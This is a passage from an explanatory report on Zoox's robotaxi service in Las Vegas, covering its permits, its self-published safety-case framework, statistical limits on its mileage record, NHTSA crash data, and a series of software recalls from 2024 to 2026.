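State law prevents Clark County from imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on autonomous vehicles or the people who operate them. A county spokesperson told Gioino that the county does not authorize robotaxis on its roads but is "directly impacted" by them, and listed the fire department, business licensing and the airport among the services affected.

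The NTA included Harry Reid International Airport in the area it approved for Aviari, Waymo and Tesla, but each company must also get authorization from the Clark County Department of Aviation before serving it. Zoox began its own rides between the airport and the Strip on September 3. Uber may need separate permission to offer the same trip. Kommersant did not mention the airport among the areas served when Zoox joined the Uber app in November.

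KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported that before Zoox began charging for rides, it warned that it might add a fee for trips to or from the airport. The station did not give an amount. It is unclear whether the fee passes on a charge from the airport, but the state's ban on local fees presumably does not cover what an airport charges for the use of its property. Zoox shows the full price in the app before a rider books.

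### Stops at hotels and venues

Fortune (2025) reported that Zoox began in 2025 with a few stops, all at pre-approved locations. Zoox has since arranged designated areas at T-Mobile Arena and the Sphere, a concert venue. Passengers may have to pay an extra fee at either venue.

Fixed stops matter more on the Strip than on most city streets. Many casinos are set back from a busy road and have private driveways and several entrances. A human driver who can't find a passenger can phone them or try another door. A robotaxi needs a place on its map where it can stop without blocking traffic, and the passenger has to know which entrance to use. Both are especially important after a concert or a game, when thousands of people leave at once.

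The state's rules also limit where the vehicles can wait. When Waymo responded to the taxi companies' objections to its own application, it pointed out that a robotaxi on call generally may not stand or park within 50 feet of a taxi stand. Robotaxi companies also may not solicit passengers, so a Zoox can't wait outside a casino to attract people walking past. If taxis already have the best spot by the main entrance, the hotel has to put the robotaxis somewhere else, possibly a longer walk away.

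Uber and Zoox's November partnership with MGM Resorts is meant to address these practical problems at MGM's large group of hotels. It gives them a property owner's cooperation, but it doesn't replace any state permit or cover hotels that belong to other companies, such as Resorts World. It is unclear whether MGM could offer Waymo or Tesla similar arrangements.

### Checking the approvals

A paid Zoox ride in Las Vegas depends on these approvals, though the last two apply only to trips that use the property concerned:

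| Approval | Who gives it | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption from parts of eight federal vehicle standards | NHTSA | NHTSA's notice of the grant and the Operational Authorization |
| Registration of the vehicle | Nevada DMV | Chapter 482A for the requirements, and the DMV for a vehicle's status |
| Permit to sell driverless rides | NTA | The NTA's published permits and meeting records, under AVNC 001 for Zoox and AVNC 004 for Aviari |
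| Access to Harry Reid International Airport | Clark County Department of Aviation | The department, or the pickup instructions in the app |
| Use of a stop at a hotel or venue | The property's owner or operator | The property's directions for visitors, since the contracts are usually private |

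## Deciding whether the driving software is safe enough

Zoox itself decided when its software was good enough to drive passengers on its own. NHTSA, the Nevada DMV and the NTA each approved part of the service, but none of them made that decision. Every US developer is in much the same position because there is no federal performance standard for an ADS. Most developers explain little about how they decide.

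Zoox published its method in August 2026, in the week it began charging fares. It hoped publishing it would build public trust, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe*. The full text is in CleanTechnica's *The Zoox Safety Case Framework* (2026).

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Zoox published the structure of its argument and described the kinds of evidence it collects, but left out the results.

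### From hazards to tests

Zoox starts by working out what could go wrong, using several standard methods. In failure modes and effects analysis, engineers suppose that a part such as a brake actuator has failed, then trace the consequences. In fault tree analysis, they work backward from a bad outcome to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They use a third method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, to look for dangerous interactions between parts that are all working as designed. For example, a robotaxi could stop in an unsafe place because a remote adviser misread the screen.

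The engineers turn these hazards into design requirements and test scenarios. Zoox then estimates the risk from the driving software, the vehicle and the company's operations.

Zoox relies heavily on simulation to test its driving software. Engineers invent traffic situations, and an optimization program varies them to find the versions most likely to end in a collision. This search produces far more collisions than ordinary driving would, so Zoox weights the results by how often its vehicles meet each situation on real roads. As a made-up example, suppose the software crashes in one of every 1,000 simulations of a car cutting in, and a car cuts in front of a robotaxi once every 500 miles. Cut-ins would then cause one collision per 500,000 miles. Zoox also replays recordings from its fleet through the newest software, using machine learning to pick out rare and dangerous moments.

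Simulation can miss situations that nobody thought to include. According to Zoox, scenes that are hard to interpret from sensor data are also hard to simulate accurately and rarely appear in its recordings, so the company stages them on closed courses.

Zoox also concedes that some emergencies, such as a child running out from behind a bus, may be so rare that failing to stop barely changes the overall crash rate. The company therefore keeps a separate set of simulated emergencies, in which the robotaxi must do at least as well as "nominal human drivers". On the road, a second system, which has its own perception, checks each path the main software plans and can intervene if it predicts a collision.

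For the vehicle, Zoox follows ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars. Its engineers rate how critical each safety goal is, then deliberately introduce faults in software, in hardware on a test bench, and in whole vehicles on a closed course. They check whether backup parts keep the robotaxi working or bring it to a safe stop.

Operational risk comes mainly from teleguidance. Zoox estimates how often its remote staff will make mistakes and how often their tools will malfunction, and includes both in its total risk.

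### One figure for the whole system

Zoox expresses the total as the average number of miles the fleet should drive between events. It separately estimates collisions, injuries (including minor ones) and deaths, and counts harm to anyone involved, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles.

Risks from different causes can be combined by adding their event rates, but not their miles per event. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the software causes one injury per 2 million miles, and that hardware faults and operational mistakes each cause one per 10 million. Those rates are 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1 injuries per million miles, which add up to 0.7, or about one injury every 1.4 million miles.

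Zoox updates this estimate before any safety-relevant change to its software, hardware or operating procedures. If the estimate misses the company's target, the change should not reach public roads. Qi Hommes, the Zoox vice president in charge of this work, told Axios that she believed no other company added up the risk from all three sources.

Zoox derives the target from human crash data. It uses two NHTSA databases, a sample of crashes reported to police and a record of fatal crashes. It adds federal mileage estimates and data from SHRP2, a research program that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. Zoox divides the data by road speed and weights them to match the roads in its service area. If a quarter of the robotaxis' miles are on 45 mph roads, those roads should account for a quarter of the miles in the benchmark.

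Speed is the only adjustment for local conditions that Zoox describes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that NHTSA's sample of police-reported crashes can't be narrowed to a single city or even a state. Zoox's benchmark may therefore represent typical American streets with matching speed limits better than it represents the Las Vegas Strip at midnight. If people crash more often on the Strip than on similar streets elsewhere, the benchmark is harder to beat than a local one would be.

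The human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, so a sober, attentive driver would be a higher standard. Teoh and colleagues consider the average a legitimate baseline, but warn that a fleet that beats it is not necessarily "safe".

### Testing without a steering wheel

Waymo drove millions of miles with a person at the wheel before it let its cars drive alone. The person could take over when the software made a mistake, and the engineers could learn from it. Zoox can't test its purpose-built robotaxi this way, because nobody inside can take control. "We had to go with a more analytical simulation, data-based approach," Hommes told Axios.

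Before Zoox clears new software for driverless use, it runs the software on public roads in retrofitted test vehicles, many of them Toyota Highlanders, while human drivers watch. This is a good way to test whether the system notices a cyclist and chooses a sensible path, but it tests the robotaxi itself less well, because the robotaxi has a different shape, its own brakes and the ability to drive in either direction. To test those features, Zoox has to rely more on simulation, closed courses and its experience with the driverless fleet.

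Sudden braking and unpredictable maneuvers during supervised testing of Waymo and Zoox vehicles have also injured test drivers, some of whom needed months off work, according to Richman (2026) in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*.

Zoox began its driverless service with a small fleet, compared the results with its engineers' predictions, and kept updating the data. This is a sensible way to check a model and exposes few people to harm if the model is wrong. Hommes said that 3 million miles of driving now gave the company "quite a high confidence in our analytical prediction". But Zoox makes separate predictions for collisions, injuries and deaths, and 3 million miles is a much better test of some than of others.

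### What 3 million miles can prove

Even if nobody died in those 3 million miles, the death rate could still be above zero, since a fairly dangerous fleet could by chance drive that far without a death.

When a fleet has had no deaths, statisticians can still estimate how high its death rate might plausibly be. If deaths occur independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the chance of none in *m* miles is e^(−*rm*), which falls to 5% when *rm* is about 3. The highest plausible rate, at 95% confidence, is therefore about 3 divided by the number of miles driven. For Zoox, which has driven 3 million miles, that is about one death per million miles.

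The US road death rate in the first half of 2026 was 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles, as Potter reported in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*. For all of 2025 it was 1.10, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026). A record of no deaths over 3 million miles is compatible with a rate of one per million miles, or 100 per 100 million, which is nearly 100 times the national average. Zoox's rate is probably nowhere near that high, but these miles are too few to rule it out.

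To show with the same confidence that its death rate is no higher than 1.02, Zoox would need to drive about 294 million miles without a death. At 3 million miles a year, that would take 98 years. A single death would raise the requirement to about 465 million miles. If "significantly safer" meant half the human death rate, Zoox would need 588 million miles without a death. Waymo's total of 220 million miles is below all of these requirements.

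The national rate is a rough standard for a city taxi because it includes freeways and country roads. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles in four urban areas, excluding freeways. That is one driver per 45 million miles, and about 136 million miles without a fatal crash would be enough to show that Zoox matches this rate. That distance is less than half of what the national benchmark requires, but still 45 times what Zoox has driven.

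Less serious crashes happen much more often, so they provide useful evidence sooner. The table applies the same calculation to several human crash rates. The first two come from an estimate, cited in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), that required reconciling two conflicting datasets. The next three come from Teoh and colleagues.

| Event | Human drivers: average miles per event | Events expected in 3 million miles at the human rate | Event-free miles needed to match the human rate |
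|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, however minor | 15,414 | 195 | 46,000 |
| Crash with an impact of at least 5 mph | 85,027 | 35 | 255,000 |
| Crash reported to police | 246,000 | 12 | 740,000 |
| Injury crash reported to police | 671,000 | 4.5 | 2 million |
| Fatal crash in the four urban areas | 45 million | 0.07 | 136 million |
| Death, all US roads | 98 million | 0.03 | 294 million |

Any real fleet will have some crashes in 3 million miles, so the more practical question is whether Zoox has clearly fewer than human drivers do. If its true rates were half the human ones, it would have about 97 crashes of all kinds over that distance. That count is compatible with a long-run average of roughly 79 to 118, well below the human figure of 195. But Zoox would have only about two police-reported injury crashes, which is compatible with an average anywhere from 0.2 to 7. That range includes the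 human figure of 4.5, so the data could not show that Zoox was safer by that measure.

Hommes's confidence is therefore reasonable for minor collisions, premature for injuries unless the record is exceptionally good, and hard to justify for deaths. Zoox's estimate of its death rate has to come almost entirely from simulation and modeling.

Minor crashes are also an imperfect guide to serious ones. A cautious vehicle that often stops suddenly may have many minor collisions but injure hardly anyone, while another may drive smoothly for years and then fail badly in an unusual situation. Zoox also drove some of the 3 million miles with software versions it has since replaced, and an update that fixes one fault can introduce another.

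### What the crash reports show

The main public source on Zoox's crashes is a database that NHTSA set up in 2021. The agency requires certain manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems so that it can respond to safety concerns, according to its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. A company must report a crash if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it. In May 2026, NHTSA applied to keep collecting the reports for another three years, with modifications, in *Incident Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*.

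Teoh and colleagues made the most careful count of Zoox's crashes, using reports from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, cases in which a person was driving and events that weren't crashes. Of the 736 crashes left, 53 involved Zoox. The researchers judged that a reasonable person would have reported five of those to the police and might have reported another five, and that the other 43 were too minor to report.

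None of the 53 Zoox crashes appears to have involved a driverless vehicle, since every crash the researchers classified as driverless was Waymo's or Cruise's. The best independent count of Zoox's crashes therefore mostly or entirely covers supervised test cars, and it ends nine months before the public service opened in Las Vegas.

By March 2026, NHTSA had logged 123 collisions involving Zoox vehicles in autonomous mode, according to The Next Web's *Zoox has shown its safety workings* (2026). The fleet grew, and the 123 collisions may include incidents of the kind that Teoh and colleagues removed, so the rise from 53 does not show that the driving got worse.

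Dividing Zoox's 123 reported collisions by 3 million miles doesn't give a meaningful crash rate, because the mileage covers only the robotaxis, while the collision reports also cover Zoox's test cars. Platform Aeronaut's *SGO Crash Reports*, a partial listing of the federal data, includes three Zoox crashes from June and July 2026 among its 50 most recent entries. Two involved Highlander test cars and one involved a robotaxi.

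In June, a Zoox test vehicle was slowing for a red light in Las Vegas when a car hit it from behind (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-15638*). In July, another driver ran into the back of an occupied robotaxi that had stopped in Austin for a pedestrian and a dog (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-15722*). The Zoox software seems to have behaved properly in both cases. Responsibility is less clear for a February crash in San Francisco, where a test vehicle stopped abruptly just after a left turn and the car behind hit it (Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30610-14152*), because a needless stop can help cause a rear-end crash.

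The companies write these accounts themselves, and nearly all the ones Teoh and colleagues read had parts blacked out. Until June 2025, companies had to report any physical contact. NHTSA then set damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, so a later fall in the number of reports might reflect the new rule.

NHTSA's analysts are cautious about the data. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) examined 1,493 crashes across the industry from July 2021 to June 2025. Espeland (2026) presented the same set for the agency and said that "no safety claims are being made".

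### Why Waymo's record doesn't transfer

Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so researchers can calculate its crash rate. Teoh and colleagues studied about 50 million of those miles, from 2021 to 2024, and found 64 crashes that a person would or might have reported to police. That is 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Allowing for chance, the reduction is plausibly between 60% and 75%. Waymo's injury crash rate was 0.28 per million miles, 81% lower than the human rate of 1.49.

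Waymo's own peer-reviewed research, which covers more than 220 million miles, found that its cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

The independent study is more persuasive than Waymo's, even though it covers fewer miles, because Waymo has an interest in its own results. Its weaknesses are that the researchers had to judge from short, incomplete descriptions whether a person would have called the police, and that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars had nobody inside, which reduces injuries without making the driving any better. But people report only about half of all crashes, and the researchers tried to allow for this by leaving out minor Waymo crashes. Studies using other methods have reached similar conclusions.

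This is good evidence that a robotaxi can be safer than human drivers, but very weak evidence about whether Zoox's is. Waymo and Zoox use different software and vehicles, and Waymo has learned from far more driving. Teoh and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other companies, or even to Waymo in new cities. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was slightly higher than theirs in Austin, though Waymo had driven few miles there. Results that vary this much between cities are a poor basis for predicting another company's results in Las Vegas.

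Two robotaxi companies can be very different. Cruise ran driverless cars in San Francisco at the same time as Waymo, but stopped in October 2023 after another vehicle knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise car, which then dragged the pedestrian.

Researchers cannot make the same calculation for Zoox because only Waymo volunteers the necessary mileage data, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Zoox's round figure of 3 million miles is not detailed enough to match with the crash reports.

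### Zoox as its own examiner

Zoox chose the hazards, built the simulations, set the target and decided that it had met it. Axios cautioned that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is "not an independent certification". The Next Web complained that Zoox never defines how much safer than a human driver "significantly safer" is, and does not publish the figure its fleet currently achieves.

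Zoox published the framework three weeks after its heavy-smoke recall, which it made because a robotaxi had driven into a fire scene. The software in the recalled vehicles had presumably passed the company's clearance. One failure doesn't discredit the method, which includes monitoring the fleet and correcting what the tests missed. But smoke is a foreseeable hazard, and the closed-course tests are meant to cover hard-to-see scenes.

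Zoox responds that it had no alternative, because its vehicle can't collect supervised miles, and that real driving has since supported its predictions. It also promises to share its progress with regulators, riders and the public. Its chief executive, Aicha Evans, said on August 10, the day paid rides began, that autonomous vehicles need regulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Zoox CEO says autonomous vehicles need regulation*).

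The first part of this answer is convincing. A company that builds a car without controls has to depend on analysis, and Zoox uses recognizable engineering methods. Its framework is also specific enough for outside experts to criticize. The second part is much weaker while Zoox keeps both its predictions and its results private. When NHTSA granted the exemption, its administrator, Morrison, also seemed to want more evidence. He told Reuters that the agency still wanted to be sure the driving system would behave as it should, according to Carrier Management.

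Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised miles. Waymo supports better reporting, and the industry's trade association has proposed a national data repository, but legislation has stalled in Congress, Axios reported. Zoox could publish its mileage without a new law, alongside its safety target and its current estimate. It already has most of the figures because its first exemption required it to give NHTSA monthly mileage for every robotaxi.

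## Crashes and recalls during testing, 2024 to mid-2025

Zoox keeps most of its safety results private, but when it recalls software it has to tell NHTSA what went wrong, and NHTSA publishes the explanation. Crashes in Las Vegas and San Francisco led to three recalls in the first half of 2025, before Zoox opened its robotaxis to the public. Nobody was badly hurt, but the recalls are informative because the faulty software was installed across Zoox's fleet.

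### How a company recalls its own fleet

A recall is a manufacturer's formal notice to NHTSA that a product has a safety defect, along with the remedy. The manufacturer files a Part 573 report, named after the regulation that requires it. The report describes the defect, its cause and the danger, states how many vehicles have the defect, and gives a chronology of how the manufacturer discovered it. NHTSA then numbers the recall and publishes a letter acknowledging it.

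Zoox declared the recall complete in the same document that announced it, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), because it had already updated every vehicle in use on public roads. The company explained that it "solely owns, operates, and directly controls" the equipment and had never offered it for sale. It therefore had no other owners to notify. After announcing a recall of privately owned cars, a manufacturer still has to write to the owners and provide a repair, and some owners never get it done.

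NHTSA's *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025) is a standard letter whose requirements have little effect here, because there are no purchasers and the vehicles already have the new software. The letter reminds Zoox that it may not sell defective equipment or put it into commerce until it has fixed the defect. It also asks for eight quarterly progress reports, starting after the company notifies purchasers.

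For Zoox, a recall mainly serves to put a fault on the public record. The repair is much easier than in an ordinary recall because the company can update its whole fleet within a day or two, but a faulty update can spread just as quickly.

Zoox describes all three recalls as voluntary, meaning that NHTSA did not order them. But a manufacturer must report a safety defect once it concludes that its product has one, so the company's discretion is in deciding whether a defect exists. Zoox's Safety Committee makes that decision, and in the first of these cases it took more than ten months.

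### Two motorcycles and a braking problem

On April 24, 2024, a Zoox Highlander test car was turning right at low speed in Spring Valley, next to Las Vegas, when its software braked too hard for a cyclist beside it. The safety driver took over. A motorcyclist who was accelerating, apparently to overtake, ran into the back of the Highlander and fell. The motorcyclist reported no injuries and rode away, but the safety driver later complained of lower back pain, according to Zoox's account in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024).

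Four days later, another Highlander was pulling away from a traffic light in San Francisco. A motorcyclist riding between the lanes came up quickly behind the car and crossed from its left to its right. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked hard, and the motorcycle hit the right rear of the car. In the crash report, which Platform Aeronaut also republished, Zoox wrote that the rider appeared to have scraped his hands but declined medical attention.

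The two crashes injured one motorcyclist and one Zoox driver, according to the Associated Press story *Amazon's self-driving robotaxi unit Zoox under investigation by US*, published by KSL. Many news reports say, less accurately, that the crashes injured two motorcyclists.

The two crashes seem to have had different causes. The San Francisco fault was in prediction. In Spring Valley, the system detected the cyclist but reacted too strongly, which suggests a fault in planning. According to Shepardson and Sophia's *Amazon's Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue*, this fault could occur when a light had just turned green and a cyclist was in or near an adjacent crosswalk. A careful human driver might also hesitate there, so the software's main error was braking too hard.

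Zoox wrote in the crash reports that each vehicle had braked, but didn't mention the cyclist or call the braking unnecessary. It supplied those details in the recall report almost 11 months later.

### The investigation and Zoox's objection

NHTSA opened an investigation, preliminary evaluation PE24-015, on May 10, 2024. The agency confirmed in its opening notice, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2024), that the driving system had been operating before both crashes. Both happened in daylight and in conditions for which Zoox had designed the system.

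On May 30, NHTSA sent Zoox 13 sets of questions in *Information Request ID PE24015-1* (2024). The agency was concerned that both vehicles had braked for someone who was not ahead of them. A motorcyclist following a car can often see why it might stop if a pedestrian steps in front of it, but has much less warning when the car brakes for a cyclist at its side or for the motorcycle itself.

NHTSA asked how often the software had braked at more than 0.4 g, which slows a vehicle by almost 9 mph every second. It wanted these figures by month and place from June 2021 to May 2024, along with the miles driven, so that it could calculate a rate. For each relevant crash, it also asked for video, the paths the software had predicted for other road users, and the confidence assigned to those predictions. If Zoox failed to answer fully, it risked a fine of up to $27,168 per violation per day, with a maximum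 of about $136 million.

Zoox replied on July 12. When it sent more information in September, it asked NHTSA to keep the whole file confidential indefinitely. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Zoox argued that competitors could use the file to learn how its driving system perceives, predicts and plans. Outsiders therefore can't check some of the evidence, as with Zoox's later application for the exemption.

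According to the chronology Zoox attached to the recall, the company met with NHTSA repeatedly from August 2024 to February 2025. Zoox argued that neither kind of braking was a defect or an unreasonable risk, because the situations were unlikely and the consequences minor. It added that neither problem had recurred since April 28, 2024, or had ever occurred in a driverless robotaxi.

NHTSA was not persuaded. On March 6, 2025, two days after another meeting, Zoox's Safety Committee agreed to file a recall "in light of NHTSA's position and in the interest of promoting transparency". On March 13, the company reported recall 25E-019, which covered 258 vehicles.

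NHTSA closed the investigation on March 31. Its closing summary, *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), concluded that hard braking had contributed to four collisions, twice as many as Zoox described in its chronology. Three caused injuries, and all four involved a "vulnerable road user", meaning someone not protected by a car, such as a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. NHTSA did not describe the two that Zoox left out. The report number of one suggests that it happened before April 2024, which would be consistent with Zoox's claim that there were no later cases.

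Zoox may have been right that these situations are rare, but there is too little public evidence to tell. Its argument about severity is weaker. The known injuries were slight, but a fall from a motorcycle can be serious even at low speed, and a following truck could make it much worse. The risk is also hard to call reasonable because Zoox could remove it with a software update, and had already done so by the time it filed.

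### How Zoox fixed the braking

Zoox took what it called an "interim containment action" the day after each crash, but the chronology gives no details. The Robot Report's *Zoox issues voluntary software recall for 258 vehicles* (2025) mentions unspecified "operational mitigations" for the robotaxis and extra awareness training for safety drivers and remote teleguidance staff. The training may have helped a little, but in both April crashes the safety driver took over only after the car had begun to brake, and the motorcycle still hit the car.

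The retrofitted test vehicles received new software on July 30, 2024, and Zoox lifted their interim measures. The driverless robotaxis did not get their new software until November 7, and Zoox has not explained why they got it later. Their interim measures stayed in place until then, which makes the delay less worrying, though it is hard to know how much protection those measures gave.

NHTSA closed the case partly because data from Zoox showed that the update had resolved the hard braking. The agency reserved the right to act again if circumstances changed. Eight days later, a Zoox robotaxi crashed in Las Vegas because of a different fault.

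### The car that did not pull out

On the afternoon of April 8, 2025, an empty robotaxi was traveling east in the right-hand lane of a Las Vegas street. A car pulled slowly out of a driveway, apparently to turn left across the robotaxi's path. The software predicted that the car would keep going, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right, presumably to pass behind it. The car stopped instead, and the robotaxi braked hard but still hit the car's front left side.

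The failure was in prediction. Zoox wrote that its software could make an "inaccurately confident" prediction when a vehicle edged out of a driveway and then stopped. The more confident a prediction is, the less the planning software prepares for other possibilities. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software predicts a 60% chance that the car will pull out and a 40% chance that it will stop. The robotaxi should then choose a speed and path that are safe in both cases. If the predicted chance of pulling out is 99%, the robotaxi may steer for the space where the car is now, because the software predicts that the space will soon be empty.

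Zoox found that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. It didn't explain why, but braking distance is a likely reason. Braking distance increases with the square of speed, so a vehicle needs more than three times as much room to stop from 45 mph as from 25 mph. At lower speeds, the robotaxi would probably have had time to correct its mistake. Zoox's crash report lists a speed of 11 mph, presumably measured after the robotaxi had braked.

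Zoox wrote in its recall report that there were no injuries, which was what it knew at the time. The other driver later submitted a claim for neck, back and left wrist pain. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025) shows that Zoox added the claim to its crash report in June, but the entry is still labeled "No Injuries Reported". That label is no longer accurate because the driver has reported being hurt, although the claim does not prove an injury.

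Zoox paused all its driverless vehicles on the day of the crash. On April 10, after simulation and analysis, it resumed driving in areas where speeds stayed below 40 mph but temporarily kept the robotaxis off faster routes in Las Vegas. NHTSA later set a higher limit of 45 mph for the exempted robotaxis, so the service may use roads fast enough for the fault to occur without the fix.

By April 11, Zoox had identified the cause and begun testing new software in simulation and in retrofitted vehicles. The update passed the company's safety clearance on April 15. Zoox installed it on all affected vehicles over the next two days, then resumed full operations. It first reported the recall to NHTSA on April 25, according to NHTSA's *ADS Software Error May Cause Crash* (2025).

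Nine days is a short time to diagnose, rewrite, test and install software for a whole fleet. Because of the partial pause, Zoox did not have to keep running the faulty version on fast roads while it worked. But the company did not publish test results or say what it had changed, so readers have to rely on its claim that the new version was better. The recall covers software in use from August 1, 2024, so the faulty software may have been on public roads for eight months before it caused a known crash.

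### The rider beside the robotaxi

Another crash happened in San Francisco on May 8, 2025, three weeks after Zoox finished the April update. An empty robotaxi was preparing to turn right when it braked to a stop for a person on an electric scooter. The rider hit the robotaxi's right rear side and fell to the ground next to it, and the robotaxi then started to move again while the rider was still on the ground.

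Zoox emphasized that its robotaxi was stationary when the rider hit it, NBC Miami reported. The recall concerned what the robotaxi did after the collision. Zoox wrote in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that the robotaxi "started to move" without touching the rider. The rider had fallen on its right, the direction it was turning. According to the crash report in Platform Aeronaut, the robotaxi completed its right turn and stopped a short distance down the next street.

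The rider reported a chipped tooth and jaw pain, declined medical attention and rode away on the scooter. Zoox attributed the injuries to the original collision.

This was a failure of detection, which includes tracking people after the sensors first detect them. When a Zoox vehicle was stationary or moving at less than 0.5 meters per second (about 1 mph), its software could lose track of a person lying in certain places right beside it, and the vehicle might then drive off. Correct prediction and planning would not have helped, because the software can't plan around a person it no longer detects.

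Zoox said the danger did not arise at higher speeds because its software was very unlikely to lose track of someone while the vehicle was moving, and because a separate system would detect an impact and alert teleguidance staff. On May 8, however, the robotaxi drove off after an impact. Zoox did not explain this in the recall report. Perhaps the impact was too light to trigger the system, or the alert caused the robotaxi to stop after the turn.

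This recall seems to concern the most dangerous fault of the three, even though the robotaxi did not touch the rider again. A person who has just fallen may be unable to get out of the way, and an empty vehicle has nobody inside to shout or press a button. The 2023 Cruise crash showed how much harm a robotaxi can do by moving in that situation.

Zoox stopped all driverless operations again, this time for 13 days. Unlike in April, it did not reopen the slower streets early, presumably because someone can fall beside a stationary vehicle on any street. By May 15 it had found the cause and prepared an update, which it tested in both robotaxis and retrofitted vehicles. Safety clearance then lasted until May 20. Zoox installed the update on May 21 and filed the recall the next day, after several discussions with NHTSA.

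The update improved how the vehicles track nearby pedestrians and prevented the vehicles from moving when someone is close, according to the Reuters report in Carrier Management. The second change is useful even if the tracking works well, because a robotaxi that waits for a person to move away is less likely to hurt them if its software misjudges exactly where they are.

The new software that Zoox cleared on April 15, after checking that it fixed the driveway problem, still had the fault that caused the robotaxi to lose track of the scooter rider in the May crash. A test designed around one crash may be a good way to prevent a repeat, but it is weak evidence that the software has no other serious faults.

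### Why the vehicle counts overlap

The dates and numbers are easiest to compare side by side:

| Recall | Vehicles | Software covered | Zoox completes the update | Zoox first reports the recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25E-019, hard braking | 258 | Versions released before November 5, 2024 | November 7, 2024 | March 13, 2025 |
| 25E-029, car leaving a driveway | 270 | In use August 1, 2024 to April 16, 2025 | April 17, 2025 | April 25, 2025 |
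| 25E-037, person beside the vehicle | 270 | In use August 1, 2024 to May 7, 2025 | May 21, 2025 | May 22, 2025 |

The three recalls covered roughly the same fleet at different times, so most vehicles appear in all three counts. The counts add up to 798, but Zoox had fewer vehicles than that. *Zoox, Inc. Recalls Reported in 2025* counts vehicles more than once by adding these recalls to one from December, for a total of "approximately 1,130 vehicles".

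The counts also combine the purpose-built robotaxis with the retrofitted test vehicles, because both used the affected software. Since NHTSA's certification investigation covered only 64 robotaxis, most of the 270 vehicles in the April and May recalls were probably retrofitted cars.

Zoox estimated that 100% of the vehicles in the April and May recalls had the faulty software, but only one vehicle crashed in each case. A bigger recall does not necessarily involve a worse fault. The December recall covered 332 vehicles, according to Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025), largely because the fleet had grown.

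## Recalls since the public service opened

On August 26, 2025, two weeks before Zoox opened free rides to the public in Las Vegas, one of its robotaxis made a wide right turn and went partly into the opposing lane. It stopped for a time in front of oncoming traffic, but no one hit it. Zoox did not finish fixing the fault until December 19, so for the first 100 days of the public service, passengers rode in vehicles that could make the same error.

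### Lane crossings at intersections

Recall 25E-090 covered 332 robotaxis and retrofitted test vehicles. Zoox described the fault as crossing a lane line "unnecessarily at or near intersections". The company had to judge which crossings were unnecessary, because a car sometimes has to cross a line, for instance to pass a delivery truck. It counted 62 unnecessary crossings between August 26 and December 5, or about four a week. In some of them the vehicle stopped in front of the oncoming lane, but Zoox did not say how many. Those were the dangerous ones, because an oncoming driver might not notice the stopped vehicle in time.

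None of the 62 crossings led to a collision, but that is too few crossings to show that the risk was low. By the statistical "rule of three", the risk could have been as high as 3 in 62, or about 5% per crossing. It was probably much lower, since many of the crossings were only partial.

Zoox found several causes:

- The software mislabeled vehicles as double-parked, or failed to label ones that were. If it mistook a line of cars at a red light for parked cars, it might have tried to drive around them.
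- The route changed unexpectedly, which could leave a vehicle badly placed for its next turn.
- The vehicle tried to avoid blocking cross traffic in an intersection and did it poorly.

Zoox only named the causes, so the examples of how each would produce a crossing are inferred. The causes seem to involve different parts of the software, which would explain why one update was not enough. An update on November 7 dealt with some of the crossings. Zoox developed and checked a second update between December 8 and 18 and installed it on every vehicle in use on December 19. Zoox did not say how many of the 62 crossings happened before November 7 and how many after, so outsiders can't tell how much the first update helped.

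Zoox's Safety Committee decided on December 16 to file the recall, and the company submitted its report on December 22, after it had fixed the vehicles. Zoox had already been discussing the crossings with NHTSA for some time, while no recall notice was available to passengers.

After the crashes of April and May 2025, Zoox had taken all its driverless vehicles off the road the same day. It reported no such pause this time. Stopping the whole fleet over one wide turn would have been excessive, but the case for some restriction grew as the number of wide turns rose. Zoox did not say in the recall report whether it kept its vehicles away from the worst intersections in the meantime.

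### The fire scene

The next recall, 26E-044, followed a single event on June 20, 2026, when an empty robotaxi drove into the scene of a fire. Moriarty places the event in Las Vegas. According to Zoox's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), heavy smoke hid the scene, and nobody had closed it off with cones. The robotaxi braked hard while trying to steer away, stopped, and then reversed with guidance from a teleguidance worker. Emergency workers afterwards put out cones that blocked two of the three through lanes. Nobody was hurt.

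The missing cones only partly excuse the fault, because a person driving toward thick smoke would usually slow down or turn onto another road without needing a cone. NHTSA had also prohibited driving in heavy smoke as a condition of the exemption that then let the robotaxis run, and a vehicle can't obey that condition if its software doesn't detect the smoke.

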